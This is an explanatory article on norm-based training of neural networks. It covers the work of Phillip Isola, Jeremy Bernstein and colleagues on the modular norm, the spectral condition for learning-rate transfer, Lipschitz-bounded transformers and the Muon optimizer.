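# Phillip Isola and Jeremy Bernstein on norm-based training of neural networks

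## Why the right step size changes as a network grows

In norm-based training, the training algorithm measures the size of each change to a neural network's weights, and sometimes the size of the weights themselves, and holds that size to a chosen value. Phillip Isola, a computer scientist at MIT, and Jeremy Bernstein, who worked with Isola there as a postdoctoral researcher, wrote two papers on it with colleagues at MIT and elsewhere.

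A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training runs examples through the network and scores its errors with a single number, the loss. It then computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change per small change in each weight, and moves all the weights a step in a direction that should lower the loss. The learning rate sets the size of that step. A rate that is too large ruins the network, and one that is too small wastes computing time. The best rate for a small network is usually wrong for a large one, and developers of very large models can rarely afford to repeat the search for the best rate at full size.

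Large, Liu and colleagues (2024) addressed that drift in *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm*. They defined one measure of size for all of a network's weights, the modular norm, and rescaled every update to a fixed size in that norm. In their experiments, a learning rate tuned on a small network then stayed close to best on wider and deeper ones. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) kept the size of the weights below chosen limits throughout training. This gives a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) a known limit on how sensitive its output can be to changes in its input.

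Isola mostly supervised the work. According to the 2024 paper's contribution statement, Bernstein started the discussions, Tim Large of Columbia University developed the theory with Bernstein's input, and Minyoung Huh and Yang Liu made the core experimental observations. Large and Bernstein did most of the writing, and Isola gave guidance and feedback throughout. Bernstein calls Isola his postdoc advisor in *Modular Manifolds*, a Thinking Machines essay on later ideas in the same line of work. On the 2025 paper, Laker Newhouse, Preston Hess and Franz Cesista share first authorship, and Isola is listed last, the usual place for a senior author. Newhouse had already developed much of the method in *Duality, Weight Decay, and Metrized Deep Learning* (2025), a graduate thesis that Isola advised.

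In Bluesky posts in December 2024, Isola introduced the modular norm paper as a paper about distance. He also advertised a talk on his Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that different large models converge on similar internal representations. His message there was that networks need no special distance measures, because such structure emerges "for free" at scale. The two messages are in tension. In an MIT lecture of practical tips that autumn, Isola told students to always tune their learning rate, which the modular norm paper is meant to make unnecessary at large scale. The longer lecture explanations cited below are Bernstein's.

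### Measuring a layer

Most of a network's weights sit in matrices. A layer takes a vector $x$ with $n_\text{in}$ entries, multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$, and passes on $Wx$, which has $n_\text{out}$ entries. Width is the number of entries in these vectors, and depth is the number of layers. A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, with small networks that process each position alone. Deep networks usually also have residual connections, which add a block's output to its input, and layer normalization, which shifts and rescales a vector so that its entries average zero and have a typical size of one.

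An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, multiplies the gradient from a small random batch of data by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights. Adam divides each weight's recent average gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients before multiplying by the learning rate, so every weight moves by roughly the learning rate, however small its gradient.

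Whether an update is large depends on the ruler. Bernstein, lecturing at MIT in the same course, advised students to answer any claim that something is too big by asking "in which norm?" A norm is a rule that assigns a size to a vector, a matrix or a whole set of weights. For the vectors inside a network, the useful one is the RMS norm, the square root of the average squared entry:

$$\|x\|_\text{RMS}=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

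A vector with $d$ entries, each +1 or −1, has RMS norm 1 for any $d$. Its Euclidean norm is $\sqrt d$, which is 10 for a hundred entries and 100 for ten thousand.

For a matrix, one can ask how much it stretches the vectors it multiplies. Any matrix stretches or shrinks vectors by fixed factors along a set of perpendicular directions, apart from rotations and reflections, and these factors are its singular values. The largest is the spectral norm, the most the matrix can stretch a vector in ordinary length. Measure input and output by RMS norm instead, and the answer is the RMS–RMS operator norm:

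$$\|W\|_{\text{RMS–RMS}}=\sqrt{\frac{n_\text{in}}{n_\text{out}}}\;\|W\|_\text{spectral}.$$

The square-root factor only converts units, and it vanishes for a square matrix.

A function $f$ has Lipschitz bound $K$ if changing the input by some amount changes the output by at most $K$ times that amount, so $\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|\le K\|x_1-x_2\|$ for every pair of inputs. For a plain matrix layer with inputs and outputs measured in RMS norm, the smallest such $K$ is the RMS–RMS operator norm. Bounds multiply when layers follow one another, so two layers with bound 2 have a combined bound of 4.

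### One step at two widths

Suppose a layer has $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs, and every input entry is +1 or −1. If every entry of the update $\Delta W$ has size 0.001, and the signs within each row either all match the input's signs or all oppose them, then each output moves by $0.001\times n$. That is 0.1 at width 100 and 10 at width 10,000, in a network whose activations should be around 1. To bring the wide layer's movement back to 0.1, the entries must be a hundred times smaller, which with Adam means a learning rate a hundred times smaller.

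Alignment does the damage here. With random signs the contributions mostly cancel and their sum grows only like $\sqrt n$, giving about 0.01 at width 100 and 0.1 at width 10,000. Real updates are closer to the aligned case, for a reason that Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, set out in two lines of algebra. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output and $\eta$ the learning rate, then a gradient step on one example is

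$$\Delta W=-\eta\,g\,x^\top,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta W\,x=-\eta\,g\,\|x\|_2^2.$$

Every row of the update is a multiple of the input $x$, so nothing cancels when the update is multiplied by $x$. On a batch of examples, the update is a sum of such updates, one per example, and its rows no longer align exactly with each input.

The aligned and random updates also show why the choice of matrix norm matters. Earlier work on normalizing updates usually used the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. At width 10,000, it is 10 for both updates. The spectral norm is 10 for the aligned update and only about 0.2 for the random one, which matches their effects on the layer's output much better.

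Measured learning rates follow the arithmetic. Lingle (2024), in *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*, trained 24-layer transformers on web text in the standard way, with Adam and a single learning rate for all weights. He tried five rates at each width, from 2⁻¹⁰ up to 2⁻² in fourfold steps. The table gives the best of the five and the validation loss it reached (lower is better), next to the loss at 2⁻⁶, the rate that suited the narrowest model:

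| Width | Best rate | Loss at best rate | Loss at 2⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2⁻⁶ | 3.706 | 3.706 |
| 512 | 2⁻⁸ | 2.967 | 2.987 |
| 2,048 | 2⁻¹⁰ | 2.738 | 7.247 |

Each time the width quadrupled, the best learning rate fell by a factor of four. The grid is coarse, and the best rate at width 2,048 was the lowest one tried, so the true optimum there may be lower. Even so, reusing the best rate from width 128 at width 2,048 was clearly worse, giving a loss of 7.247 compared with 2.738 for the best rate on the grid.

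### Correction factors and the spectral condition

The best-known earlier remedy is the maximal update parametrization, or μP. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), with Greg Yang as first author, used it to tune a small model and carry its settings over to a large one. The theory behind μP tracks the statistics of a network's activations as its width goes to infinity, and it produces a table of scaling factors. In Lingle's version for Adam, with a small model of width 128, the hidden matrices of a model of width $M$ use the base learning rate times $128/M$, which is a sixteenth of the base rate at width 2,048. The input embedding, which turns words into vectors, keeps the base rate. The output matrix starts from smaller random values than usual, and attention scores get a different divisor.

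Large and colleagues objected that these factors are specific to the optimizer, so anyone who switches optimizer has to look up or rederive them. They added, citing Lingle, that the factors are reportedly difficult to use. This somewhat overstates what Lingle wrote. He observed that μP was not yet widely adopted, perhaps because of its complex implementation, many variants and difficult theory. His experiments mostly supported μP, with the learning rate transferring in most settings, including a large-scale test with models of up to 10 billion parameters.

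However, transfer became unreliable when the normalization layers had trainable scale parameters, as they do in many standard models, and transfer from the smallest model failed when he used the common form of weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights during training). *u-μP* (2024) reported similar problems. In a standard setup modelled on the Llama language models, the best settings under μP drifted with width until the researchers removed the normalization parameters and made weight decay independent of the learning rate. They attributed the cleaner results in *Tensor Programs V* partly to an unusual training setup, with a constant learning rate and many passes over the same data.

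Yang, Simon and Bernstein replaced the table of factors with one requirement per layer. Both the weight matrix and each update to it should have a spectral norm proportional to $\sqrt{n_\text{out}/n_\text{in}}$. Equivalently, their RMS–RMS operator norms should not grow or shrink with width. Activations of typical size one then stay that size from layer to layer, and each step changes them by an amount that does not depend on width. The norm guarantees only that this change is no larger than intended. The change is also not much smaller than intended, because the updates align with the inputs.

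They proved that this condition is equivalent to μP, and it explains why μP needs separate tables for SGD and Adam. For a square hidden layer, SGD needs no width correction because the raw gradient already shrinks at the right rate as width grows. Adam divides out that shrinkage, so its step size needs an explicit factor of one over width. If the update is normalized directly in the right norm, it mostly doesn't matter which optimizer produced it.

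The condition covers layers one at a time and describes scaling with width only. It doesn't specify how to divide a step among many layers or what to change as the network gets deeper. Depth raises the alignment problem again. In his lecture, Bernstein compared a stack of $L$ residual blocks to the product $(1+x/L)^L$, which approaches $e^x$ as $L$ grows. With $x=1$ and a hundred blocks, dividing each block's contribution by 100 gives a total growth of about 2.7. Dividing by $\sqrt{100}$ gives about 14,000, and not dividing at all gives $2^{100}$. The square root is the right divisor if the blocks' contributions point in unrelated directions, like the steps of a random walk, but it is far too small if they point the same way. Bernstein described the square root as standard in transformer code and said it was unclear which choice is right. The 2024 paper proposes the modular norm as a way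 both to divide the step among layers and to account for depth.

### Three claims that sound alike

In a talk abstract for the UChicago Data Science Institute, Bernstein listed automatic Lipschitz certificates, in both weights and inputs, and automatic learning-rate transfer among the uses of the modular norm. These are three separate claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others, even though all three could be described as "well-conditioned" or "predictable" training.

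**The gradient changes at a bounded rate.** Here the claim is that some number $\lambda$, the sharpness, satisfies

$$\mathcal L(w+\Delta w)\le\mathcal L(w)+\nabla\mathcal L(w)\cdot\Delta w+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\Delta w\|^2$$

for all weights $w$ and all changes $\Delta w$. The middle term is the improvement that the gradient predicts, and the last term caps how far the prediction can fall short. Anyone who knows $\lambda$ can compute a step that is certain not to raise the loss. This is a matter for proof, and it depends on the norm: a network can have a modest $\lambda$ in one norm and a useless one in another.

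If $\lambda$ stays the same as the network grows, the formula gives no reason to change the step size, so there are some grounds to expect the best learning rate to transfer. This doesn't guarantee transfer, because the inequality covers the worst case, while the best learning rate in practice depends on how thousands of noisy steps typically behave. Large and colleagues asked for a bound that is not "hopelessly lax", and only experiments can settle whether the best rate stays the same. Nor is such an inequality necessary for transfer, since μP achieved a good deal of it without one.

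Controlling the size of each update does not guarantee that the trained network has bounded sensitivity to changes in its input once the weights are fixed. When a student asked Bernstein whether such tight control would cripple a network, he answered that it applies only at the start and between consecutive steps, and that over many steps things can change much more. For example, a thousand steps of size 0.01 can add up to a change of size 10.

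A model with a single weight shows how much these properties can differ. Let $f(x)=wx$, with loss $\tfrac12(wx-y)^2$ for a target $y$. The gradient with respect to $w$ changes at the constant rate $x^2$ as $w$ moves, but the output's sensitivity to the input is $|w|$, which is unbounded.

In a deep network, a change to an early layer's weights reaches the output only through the later layers, which can multiply it by as much as their Lipschitz bound. As Newhouse and colleagues point out, the output's sensitivity to one part's weights therefore depends on how sensitive the later parts are to their inputs. A proof about gradients across the whole network needs limits on the size of the weights. Large and colleagues assumed such limits in their theory and met them at the start of training, but did not enforce them afterward.

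## How the modular norm is built and what it guarantees

A neural network is built by combining simpler functions, and Large and colleagues built the modular norm to follow that structure. They chose a norm by hand for each basic type of layer, then gave rules for combining the norms of two parts of a network into a norm for the larger part they form. Applying these rules repeatedly gives one norm for all the weights in the network.

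### Modules

A module is a layer, or a network built from layers, with four attributes:

- a forward function $M(w,x)$, which turns weights $w$ and an input $x$ into an output;
- a mass $m$, a number chosen by the user, which sets the module's share of the change each update makes to the network's output;
- a sensitivity $\mu$, which estimates how much the module can magnify a change in its input;
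- a norm on its weights, written $\|w\|_M$.

Some modules have no weights. ReLU, for example, only replaces negative entries with zero, so it has no mass and needs no weight norm.

Nothing so far requires the sensitivity and the norm to be accurate. Large and colleagues call a module well-normed if two inequalities hold at all weights and inputs:

$$\|\nabla_w M\cdot\Delta w\|\le\|\Delta w\|_M,\qquad \|\nabla_x M\cdot\Delta x\|\le\mu\,\|\Delta x\|.$$

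Each left-hand side is a linear approximation to the change in output, which is accurate for small changes. In this approximation, if the weights of a well-normed module change by 0.1 in the module's norm, the output changes by at most 0.1, and if the input changes by 0.1, the output changes by at most $0.1\mu$.

A linear layer has mass 1, sensitivity 1 and the RMS–RMS operator norm. An embedding layer also multiplies a matrix by a vector, but its input only selects one column, the vector for one word, so its norm is the largest RMS norm of any column.

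### Joining two modules

Modules can run one after the other (composition) or side by side on the same input (concatenation). With $m=m_1+m_2$, the combined module has these attributes:

| | Composition: $M_1$, then $M_2$ | Concatenation: $M_1$ beside $M_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | $m_1+m_2$ | $m_1+m_2$ |
| Sensitivity | $\mu_1\mu_2$ | $\mu_1+\mu_2$ |
| Norm | $\max\left(\mu_2\frac{m}{m_1}\lVert w_1\rVert,\ \frac{m}{m_2}\lVert w_2\rVert\right)$ | $\max\left(\frac{m}{m_1}\lVert w_1\rVert,\ \frac{m}{m_2}\lVert w_2\rVert\right)$ |

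The factor $\mu_2$ appears in the composition norm because $M_2$ can magnify the effect of a change to $w_1$. An optimizer that limits updates in this norm therefore moves $w_1$ less when $M_2$ is very sensitive. The norm for modules that sit side by side has no such factor because they don't feed into each other.

It doesn't matter in which order one groups a chain of modules, and combining well-normed modules always gives a well-normed module. Both facts follow from the definitions and the chain rule. For a network with $L$ layers, the result is

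$$\|(w_1,\dots,w_L)\|=\max_k\; s_k\|w_k\|,$$

where the architecture and the masses fix the positive numbers $s_k$.

### Normalizing an update

A normed optimizer takes the update that Adam or SGD proposes and rescales it layer by layer:

$$\Delta w_k\;\longrightarrow\;\eta\,\frac{\Delta w_k}{s_k\|\Delta w_k\|},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Each layer keeps the direction that the base optimizer chose, and its update has size exactly $\eta/s_k$. Dividing the whole update by its modular norm would also give an update of unit size, but layers with small proposed updates would then move less than their allowance.

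Finding each matrix's spectral norm is the slow part. The code estimates it by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix until the vector points along the direction the matrix stretches most. Successive updates are similar, so two multiplications per step are enough if each estimate starts from the previous step's vector. In a timing test on a small image classifier, normalization made training about 23% slower.

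Suppose a network consists of two modules of mass 1, and the second has sensitivity 2. The total mass is 2, so the norm is

$$\max\left(2\cdot\tfrac{2}{1}\|w_1\|,\ \tfrac{2}{1}\|w_2\|\right)=\max\left(4\|w_1\|,\ 2\|w_2\|\right).$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, the first module's weights move by $0.1/4=0.025$ and the second's by $0.1/2=0.05$. The second module can double the effect of the first module's update, so each module's update changes the output by at most 0.05. Together they change it by at most 0.1, the learning rate.

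If the modules instead have masses 1 and 3, the norm becomes $\max(8\|w_1\|,\tfrac43\|w_2\|)$, and the updates have sizes 0.0125 and 0.075. The first update changes the output by at most 0.025 and the second by at most 0.075. The total change is still at most 0.1, now split 1:3 between the modules.

Proposition 3 of the paper states that, for any number of well-normed modules, module $k$ contributes at most a fraction $m_k/m$ of the allowed change in output, to first order. Only the ratios between masses matter, so doubling every mass has no effect. Setting a layer's mass to zero freezes its weights. The theory doesn't determine which ratios train best, so users have to tune them.

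### Changes to the transformer

By these rules, an ordinary residual connection around a block of sensitivity 1 has sensitivity 2, which compounds with depth. Large and colleagues used a weighted average instead:

$$x\;\longmapsto\;\frac{L-1}{L}\,x+\frac1L\,\text{block}(x).$$

Each residual step has sensitivity $(L-1)/L+1/L=1$, so a stack of any depth also has sensitivity 1. (A transformer with $L$ layers has two steps per layer, an attention block and a small network, so $2L$ replaces $L$ in the formula.) The original signal fades somewhat, because its direct path through the stack carries a weight of $((L-1)/L)^L$, about 0.37 for a deep stack.

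This design also makes the size of each block's weight update independent of the network's depth. Sharing a fixed total mass among $L$ blocks multiplies each block's $s_k$ by $L$, but the factor $1/L$ in front of the block divides it by $L$, so the two cancel.

Attention needed a different correction. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for each position in the text. It scores pairs of positions by the dot product of a query $q$ and a key $k$, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to average the values $v$. Standard transformers divide the dot product by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of entries in the query. This suits random vectors, whose dot products are typically around $\sqrt d$. But if both vectors have RMS norm 1 and point the same way, their dot product is $d$. For $d=64$, dividing by $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$ reduces their score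 from 8 to 1.

Large and colleagues chose division by $d$. Their Proposition 7 shows that attention is then well-normed with sensitivity 1, as long as every query, key and value has RMS norm at most 1. To see why, write the output as $Av$, where $A$ holds the averaging weights. A small change in the inputs gives

$$\Delta(Av)\approx A\,\Delta v+(\Delta A)\,v.$$

The norm of an average is at most the largest norm among the vectors averaged, so the first term is at most $\|\Delta v\|$. The second is at most $\|\Delta q\|+\|\Delta k\|$ with division by $d$, but with division by $\sqrt d$ the same calculation gives a bound that grows with $\sqrt d$.

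Three parallel linear layers produce the queries, keys and values. Each has sensitivity 1, so by the concatenation rule their combined sensitivity is 3. A factor of 1/3 on the result of attention compensates for this.

### From sensitivity to sharpness

The bounds so far cover only the linear part of a change. A guarantee about gradients also requires a bound on curvature, so Large and colleagues gave each module three more constants. The constant $\alpha$ bounds the module's second derivative when only the weights vary, $\gamma$ bounds it when only the input varies, and $\beta$ bounds the mixed second derivative, taken once with respect to the weights and once with respect to the input. All three are necessary even when only the weights are of interest, because changing an early layer's weights changes the input of every later layer.

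Two linear layers show how curvature arises. Each layer alone has constants $(0,1,0)$, since its output $Wx$ is a straight-line function of $W$ and of $x$ separately. Chained together they compute $W_2W_1x$, and changing both matrices produces a second-order term $\Delta W_2\,\Delta W_1\,x$. The composition formula for $\alpha$ is

$$\alpha=\frac{p_1^2\alpha_1}{\mu_2}+p_2^2\alpha_2+\frac{2p_1p_2\beta_2}{\mu_2}+\frac{p_1^2\gamma_2}{\mu_2^2},$$

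where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the modules' shares of the mass. For two linear layers of equal mass only the third term survives, giving $\alpha=2\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac12$.

Proposition 4 applies such formulas to a residual stack. If the block is well-normed with sensitivity 1 and constants $(\alpha,\beta,\gamma)$, then a stack of any depth has constants no larger than

$$\left(\alpha+\beta+\tfrac{\gamma}{3},\ \ \beta+\tfrac{\gamma}{2},\ \ \gamma\right).$$

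Wong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness*, proved a similar result for the more usual residual form, $x+\tfrac{c}{L}\,\text{block}(x)$ with $c$ fixed, and without masses. In their proof, the curvature from changing a single block's weights is of order $1/L$, and there are $L$ blocks. The curvature from changing two different blocks is of order $1/L^2$, and there are about $L^2$ pairs, so both totals stay the same size as $L$ grows. They add that some networks transfer learning rates with the larger factor $1/\sqrt L$, which their worst-case bounds do not explain.

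Proposition 5 passes from the network to the loss. Let $\ell$ be the function that scores an output against its target. Let $\sigma$ bound how fast $\ell$ changes as the output moves, and let $\tau$ bound the curvature of $\ell$. By the chain rule, the loss curves for two reasons:

$$\Delta w\cdot\nabla^2\mathcal L\cdot\Delta w=\mathbb E\Big[\underbrace{\nabla\ell\cdot(\Delta w\cdot\nabla^2M\cdot\Delta w)}_{\text{the network curves}}+\underbrace{(\nabla M\cdot\Delta w)\cdot\nabla^2\ell\cdot(\nabla M\cdot\Delta w)}_{\text{the score curves}}\Big].$$

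Here $\mathbb E$ is the average over the data. The network's curvature contributes at most $\sigma\alpha\|\Delta w\|^2$. The score's curvature contributes at most $\tau\|\Delta w\|^2$, because a well-normed network's output moves by at most $\|\Delta w\|$. The sharpness of the loss in the modular norm is therefore at most $\sigma\alpha+\tau$.

A good step size depends on the size of the gradient as well as on that number. As Wong and colleagues note, the step that minimizes the upper bound on the loss is the gradient's size divided by the sharpness, so keeping the same step size as the network grows would also require gradients to stay the same size. A normed optimizer discards the gradient's size and uses a fixed learning-rate schedule instead. In his lecture, Bernstein argued that tight bounds that don't depend on scale should lead to good scaling, but he called this a thesis rather than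 a theorem.

### Where training departs from the assumptions

In their abstract, Large and colleagues limit the guarantee to networks built from "well-behaved" modules. Real transformers satisfy that condition only partly, and less reliably as training goes on.

In a linear layer, changing the weights by $\Delta W$ moves the output by up to $\|\Delta W\|\,\|x\|$, and changing the input by $\Delta x$ moves it by up to $\|W\|\,\|\Delta x\|$. The well-normed inequalities therefore hold only when both the weights and the input have norm at most 1. Bernstein and Newhouse repeat this condition for linear and embedding layers in *Modular Duality in Deep Learning* (2024).

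Large and colleagues started training from orthogonal weight matrices, whose singular values are all equal when the matrix is square. These weights have norm 1, which is exactly on the boundary, so a single update can push them over it. The experiments used no weight decay to pull them back. When a student asked about this in the lecture, Bernstein said the implementation just lets everything go outside the boundary.

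The optimizer doesn't adjust for this, because the sensitivities are fixed numbers in the code. In the equal-mass example above, suppose the second module's real sensitivity grows from 2 to 6 during training. The first module still takes steps of size 0.025, but each step can now change the output by 0.15 instead of 0.05.

Weight decay would help somewhat. Xu, Li and Lu (2026), in *On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I*, show that decay of strength $\lambda_\text{wd}$, combined with updates of bounded size, eventually keeps the weight norm to about $1/\lambda_\text{wd}$. A strength of 0.1 allows a norm of about 10, still far above 1. The 2025 paper on Lipschitz transformers enforces such limits directly.

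The ReLU activation can pass a change through at full size, so its worst-case sensitivity is 1. Large and colleagues gave it a sensitivity of $1/\sqrt2$, which is right for inputs with equally many positive and negative entries of similar size, and multiplied its output by $\sqrt2$ to bring the sensitivity back to 1. In the worst case, the scaled version has a sensitivity of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. Averaging in the residual stack keeps this error small. If every block has sensitivity $\sqrt2$, the whole stack has a sensitivity of at most about 1.5 at any depth, while ten such layers without residual connections could have a combined sensitivity of 32.

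ReLU also has a corner at zero, where its slope jumps, so no finite $\gamma$ describes it there. The same is true of the absolute value, which the authors used in their image classifiers. Their transformer used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that has no corner but has the same problem with its assigned sensitivity.

Layer normalization scales small vectors up, which also magnifies changes to them. With an input of RMS norm 0.1, it magnifies some changes tenfold. The assigned sensitivity of 1 is accurate only for inputs whose RMS norm is close to 1, and the authors describe the layer as approximately well-normed.

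Proposition 4 removes depth from the sharpness bound, but the block's constants can still depend on width. GELU acts on each entry separately. If a change of RMS norm 1 is spread evenly over $d$ entries, its second-order effect on the output is of order 1. If the whole change is in one entry, that entry changes by $\sqrt d$, so the second-order effect there is of order $d$ and its RMS norm over all entries is of order $\sqrt d$. Large and colleagues acknowledge this worst case for functions applied in parallel to many inputs. They argue that the factor is about $\sqrt3$ instead of $\sqrt d$ when the entries are normally distributed, and they expect it to stay bounded in practice.

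Xu and colleagues find the same worst-case growth, the square root of the width, for fully connected networks measured this way. They avoid it by using norms that limit each row of a matrix separately. Large and colleagues had also suggested measuring vectors by their largest entry, though mainly because the matching matrix norm takes less computation. That measure also removes the $\sqrt d$ from the GELU calculation.

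Language models train with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). With outputs measured in RMS norm, this loss has $\tau$ equal to the number of possible tokens, $n$, times the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the predicted probabilities. If the model splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, that eigenvalue is 1/2 and $\tau=n/2$, which is about 25,000 for GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

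Large and colleagues point out that the average eigenvalue is below $1/n$, so $\tau$ would be about 1 if updates moved the outputs in directions unrelated to the sharpest ones, but they add that "perhaps this is a dubious assumption." The two-token case supports this doubt, because a plain gradient step on its output layer moves the outputs exactly along the direction of largest curvature. A more cautious estimate, which assumes the outputs look like random normal numbers, gives $\tau\approx\sqrt n$, or about 224 for GPT-2, though they call that assumption possibly dubious too. The estimate for $\sigma$ also grows with $\sqrt n$.

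The vocabulary usually stays the same when a network gets wider or deeper, so these factors alone don't make the best learning rate change. But they make the bound very loose, and a step small enough to satisfy it could be far too small to be useful.

Measurements during training also suggest that practical learning rates don't come from a safety bound. For ordinary gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss with learning rate $\eta$, steps become unstable when the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. In *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability*, Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues (2026) measured sharpness in other norms, including for descent in the spectral norm. The sharpness rose during training and then oscillated around or above $2/\eta$, so the sharpness a network reaches depends partly on the learning rate. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability* (2026)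 shows that beyond this threshold, descent in these norms can still converge from some starting points but diverge from others.

Even a tight bound on sharpness would limit only the largest curvature. Bernstein compares the three sharpness constants to "generalized top eigenvalues". The speed at which gradient descent converges also depends on the smallest curvature. For example, the loss $\tfrac12(w_1^2+0.0001\,w_2^2)$ has sharpness 1 in the Euclidean norm. One gradient step with learning rate 1 brings $w_1$ to its best value, 0, but shrinks $w_2$ by only 0.01%, so halving $w_2$ takes about 7,000 steps.

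## Whether a learning rate tuned on a small model works on a large one

The proofs about the modular norm don't rule out that the best learning rate changes as a network grows, so Large and colleagues tested whether it does. They tuned the learning rate on a small network and then trained wider and deeper networks at the same rate. They also tried a range of rates at each size to find the best one.

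### The 2024 experiments

The main tests trained small GPT-style transformers on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Each model trained for 10,000 steps on batches of 128 passages, each 128 tokens long, or about 164 million tokens in total. The researchers varied the width with the depth fixed at three blocks, and the depth with the width fixed at 128. Three blocks of width 128 contain only about 600,000 weights, which was small even in 2024. The researchers ran similar tests on a set of simple children's stories, and with two kinds of image classifier, ResMLP and ResNet, on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs.

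The best learning rate for normed Adam stayed roughly constant as width grew, and it transferred much better than ordinary Adam's. Normed Adam also matched or beat ordinary Adam's loss on training and test data. The difference between the two was smaller across depth.

Normed SGD did much better than ordinary SGD and often matched Adam or came close. A likely reason is that raw gradients can differ greatly in size between layers, so a single learning rate moves some layers too far and others hardly at all. Adam already evens this out to some extent. Normalization gives SGD a similar balance with less memory, because SGD with momentum stores one running average for every weight, while Adam stores two.

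Normalization slowed training by 23% in a test on a ResMLP with eight blocks of width 64, from 101 seconds to 124. The slowdown is probably smaller for large models. Power iteration multiplies each matrix by a single vector a few times, while the forward pass alone multiplies it by 128 vectors, one per image. This adds only about 1% more arithmetic, so most of the delay probably came from the fixed overhead of running many small operations on a GPU.

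### How much of the gain came from normalization

Large and colleagues used a modified transformer in these tests. Besides normalizing the updates, they changed the residual connections, the attention scaling and several fixed multipliers, and started from orthogonal weight matrices. To check the effect of these changes, they compared ordinary Adam on nanoGPT (a widely used public implementation), ordinary Adam on their own transformer, and normed Adam on their own transformer.

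Even with ordinary Adam, the learning rate transferred better on their transformer than on nanoGPT, so normalized updates explain only part of the improvement over standard practice. The comparison left out normed Adam on an unmodified nanoGPT, which would have shown what normalization achieves without the other changes. It also didn't separate the effect of the new architecture from that of the new starting weights.

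This matters most for depth, where the factor of one over the depth in front of each block keeps the blocks' combined contribution from growing as blocks are added, whichever optimizer trains them. Large and colleagues suggested that ordinary Adam benefited from this factor, which would explain why normalization made less difference across depth than across width.

### Choosing the masses

The modular norm also requires choosing masses. In these experiments, the input and output layers each had mass 1 and all the blocks together had mass $m$, so $m$ was the only mass to tune. With $m=5$, the value used for the transformers, the blocks together receive 5/7 of the allowed change in output, and the input and output layers receive 1/7 each.

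The best mass $m$ depended on the architecture. In a sweep over ResMLPs, $m=0.5$ gave the lowest training loss at every depth. Large and colleagues suggest defaults of about 1 for ResMLP, 5 for GPT and 20 for ResNet. For a small GPT, values from about 5 to 10 worked reasonably well on three text datasets. The best mass and learning rate also carried over well from a smaller GPT to a larger one, so users can tune both on the smaller model.

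Leaving every layer with mass 1 worked badly. In a ResMLP with two layers per block, the input layer then receives 1/6 of the allowed change when there are two blocks, but only 1/66 when there are 32. Large and colleagues found that the learning rate transferred well across depth only if they fixed the blocks' total mass.

### From rescaling to Muon

A normed optimizer changes how far each layer moves but keeps the direction that Adam or SGD chose. The sharpness inequality also favours a particular direction. Its last term depends only on the size of the update, so among all updates of a given size, the best guarantee comes from the one with the largest predicted improvement:

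$$\Delta W=-\eta\,\operatorname*{arg\,max}_{\|T\|\le 1}\langle G,T\rangle,$$

where $G$ is the gradient and $\langle G,T\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries.

Bernstein and Newhouse developed this idea in *Modular Duality in Deep Learning*. A gradient describes how the loss responds to a change in the weights. Converting the gradient into a weight change requires choosing a norm, and they call this conversion a duality map. The Euclidean norm keeps the gradient's direction, which gives ordinary gradient descent, while the spectral norm gives a different update.

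To see this, write the gradient as $G=\sum_i\sigma_i u_iv_i^\top$, where the $\sigma_i$ are its singular values and the $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the matching output and input directions. Then

$$\langle G,T\rangle=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i^\top Tv_i.$$

If $T$ has spectral norm at most 1, each $u_i^\top Tv_i$ is at most 1. They all equal 1 when $T=\sum_i u_iv_i^\top$, which has the same singular vectors as the gradient but with every singular value set to 1. The RMS–RMS operator norm gives the same matrix multiplied by $\sqrt{n_\text{out}/n_\text{in}}$.

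Suppose the gradient has singular values (10, 1, 0.1). Dividing it by its spectral norm gives (1, 0.1, 0.01), so the update still acts almost entirely along one direction. The duality map gives (1, 1, 1). Both updates have spectral norm 1, but the predicted improvements are 10.1 and 11.1 per unit of learning rate. The difference can be much larger with many weaker directions. If one singular value is 10 and 999 are 1, the predicted improvements are about 110 and 1,009.

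This calculation treats the gradient as exact, but in practice it comes from a random batch, and its weakest directions may be mostly noise. In the example with three singular values, the duality map makes the weakest direction, along with any noise in it, a hundred times larger relative to the strongest. The argument is a reason to try such updates, but it doesn't show that they train better.

For a whole network, the modular norm is the largest of the layers' scaled norms, so the best update under a limit on that norm changes every layer as much as the limit allows. This justifies rescaling each layer's update separately, as Large and colleagues had done, and then changing the update's direction within each layer.

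Muon puts the spectral version into practice. Keller Jordan and colleagues, including Newhouse and Bernstein, introduced it in 2024 for the matrices in a network's hidden layers. It averages recent gradients and then brings the singular values of the result to about one. Computing the singular values exactly would be slow, so Muon uses Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. A simple version repeats

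$$X\;\longmapsto\;\tfrac32X-\tfrac12XX^\top X.$$

This changes each singular value $\sigma$ to $\tfrac32\sigma-\tfrac12\sigma^3$ and leaves the singular vectors unchanged. A singular value of 0.1 becomes about 0.15 after one step and more than 0.99 after eight.

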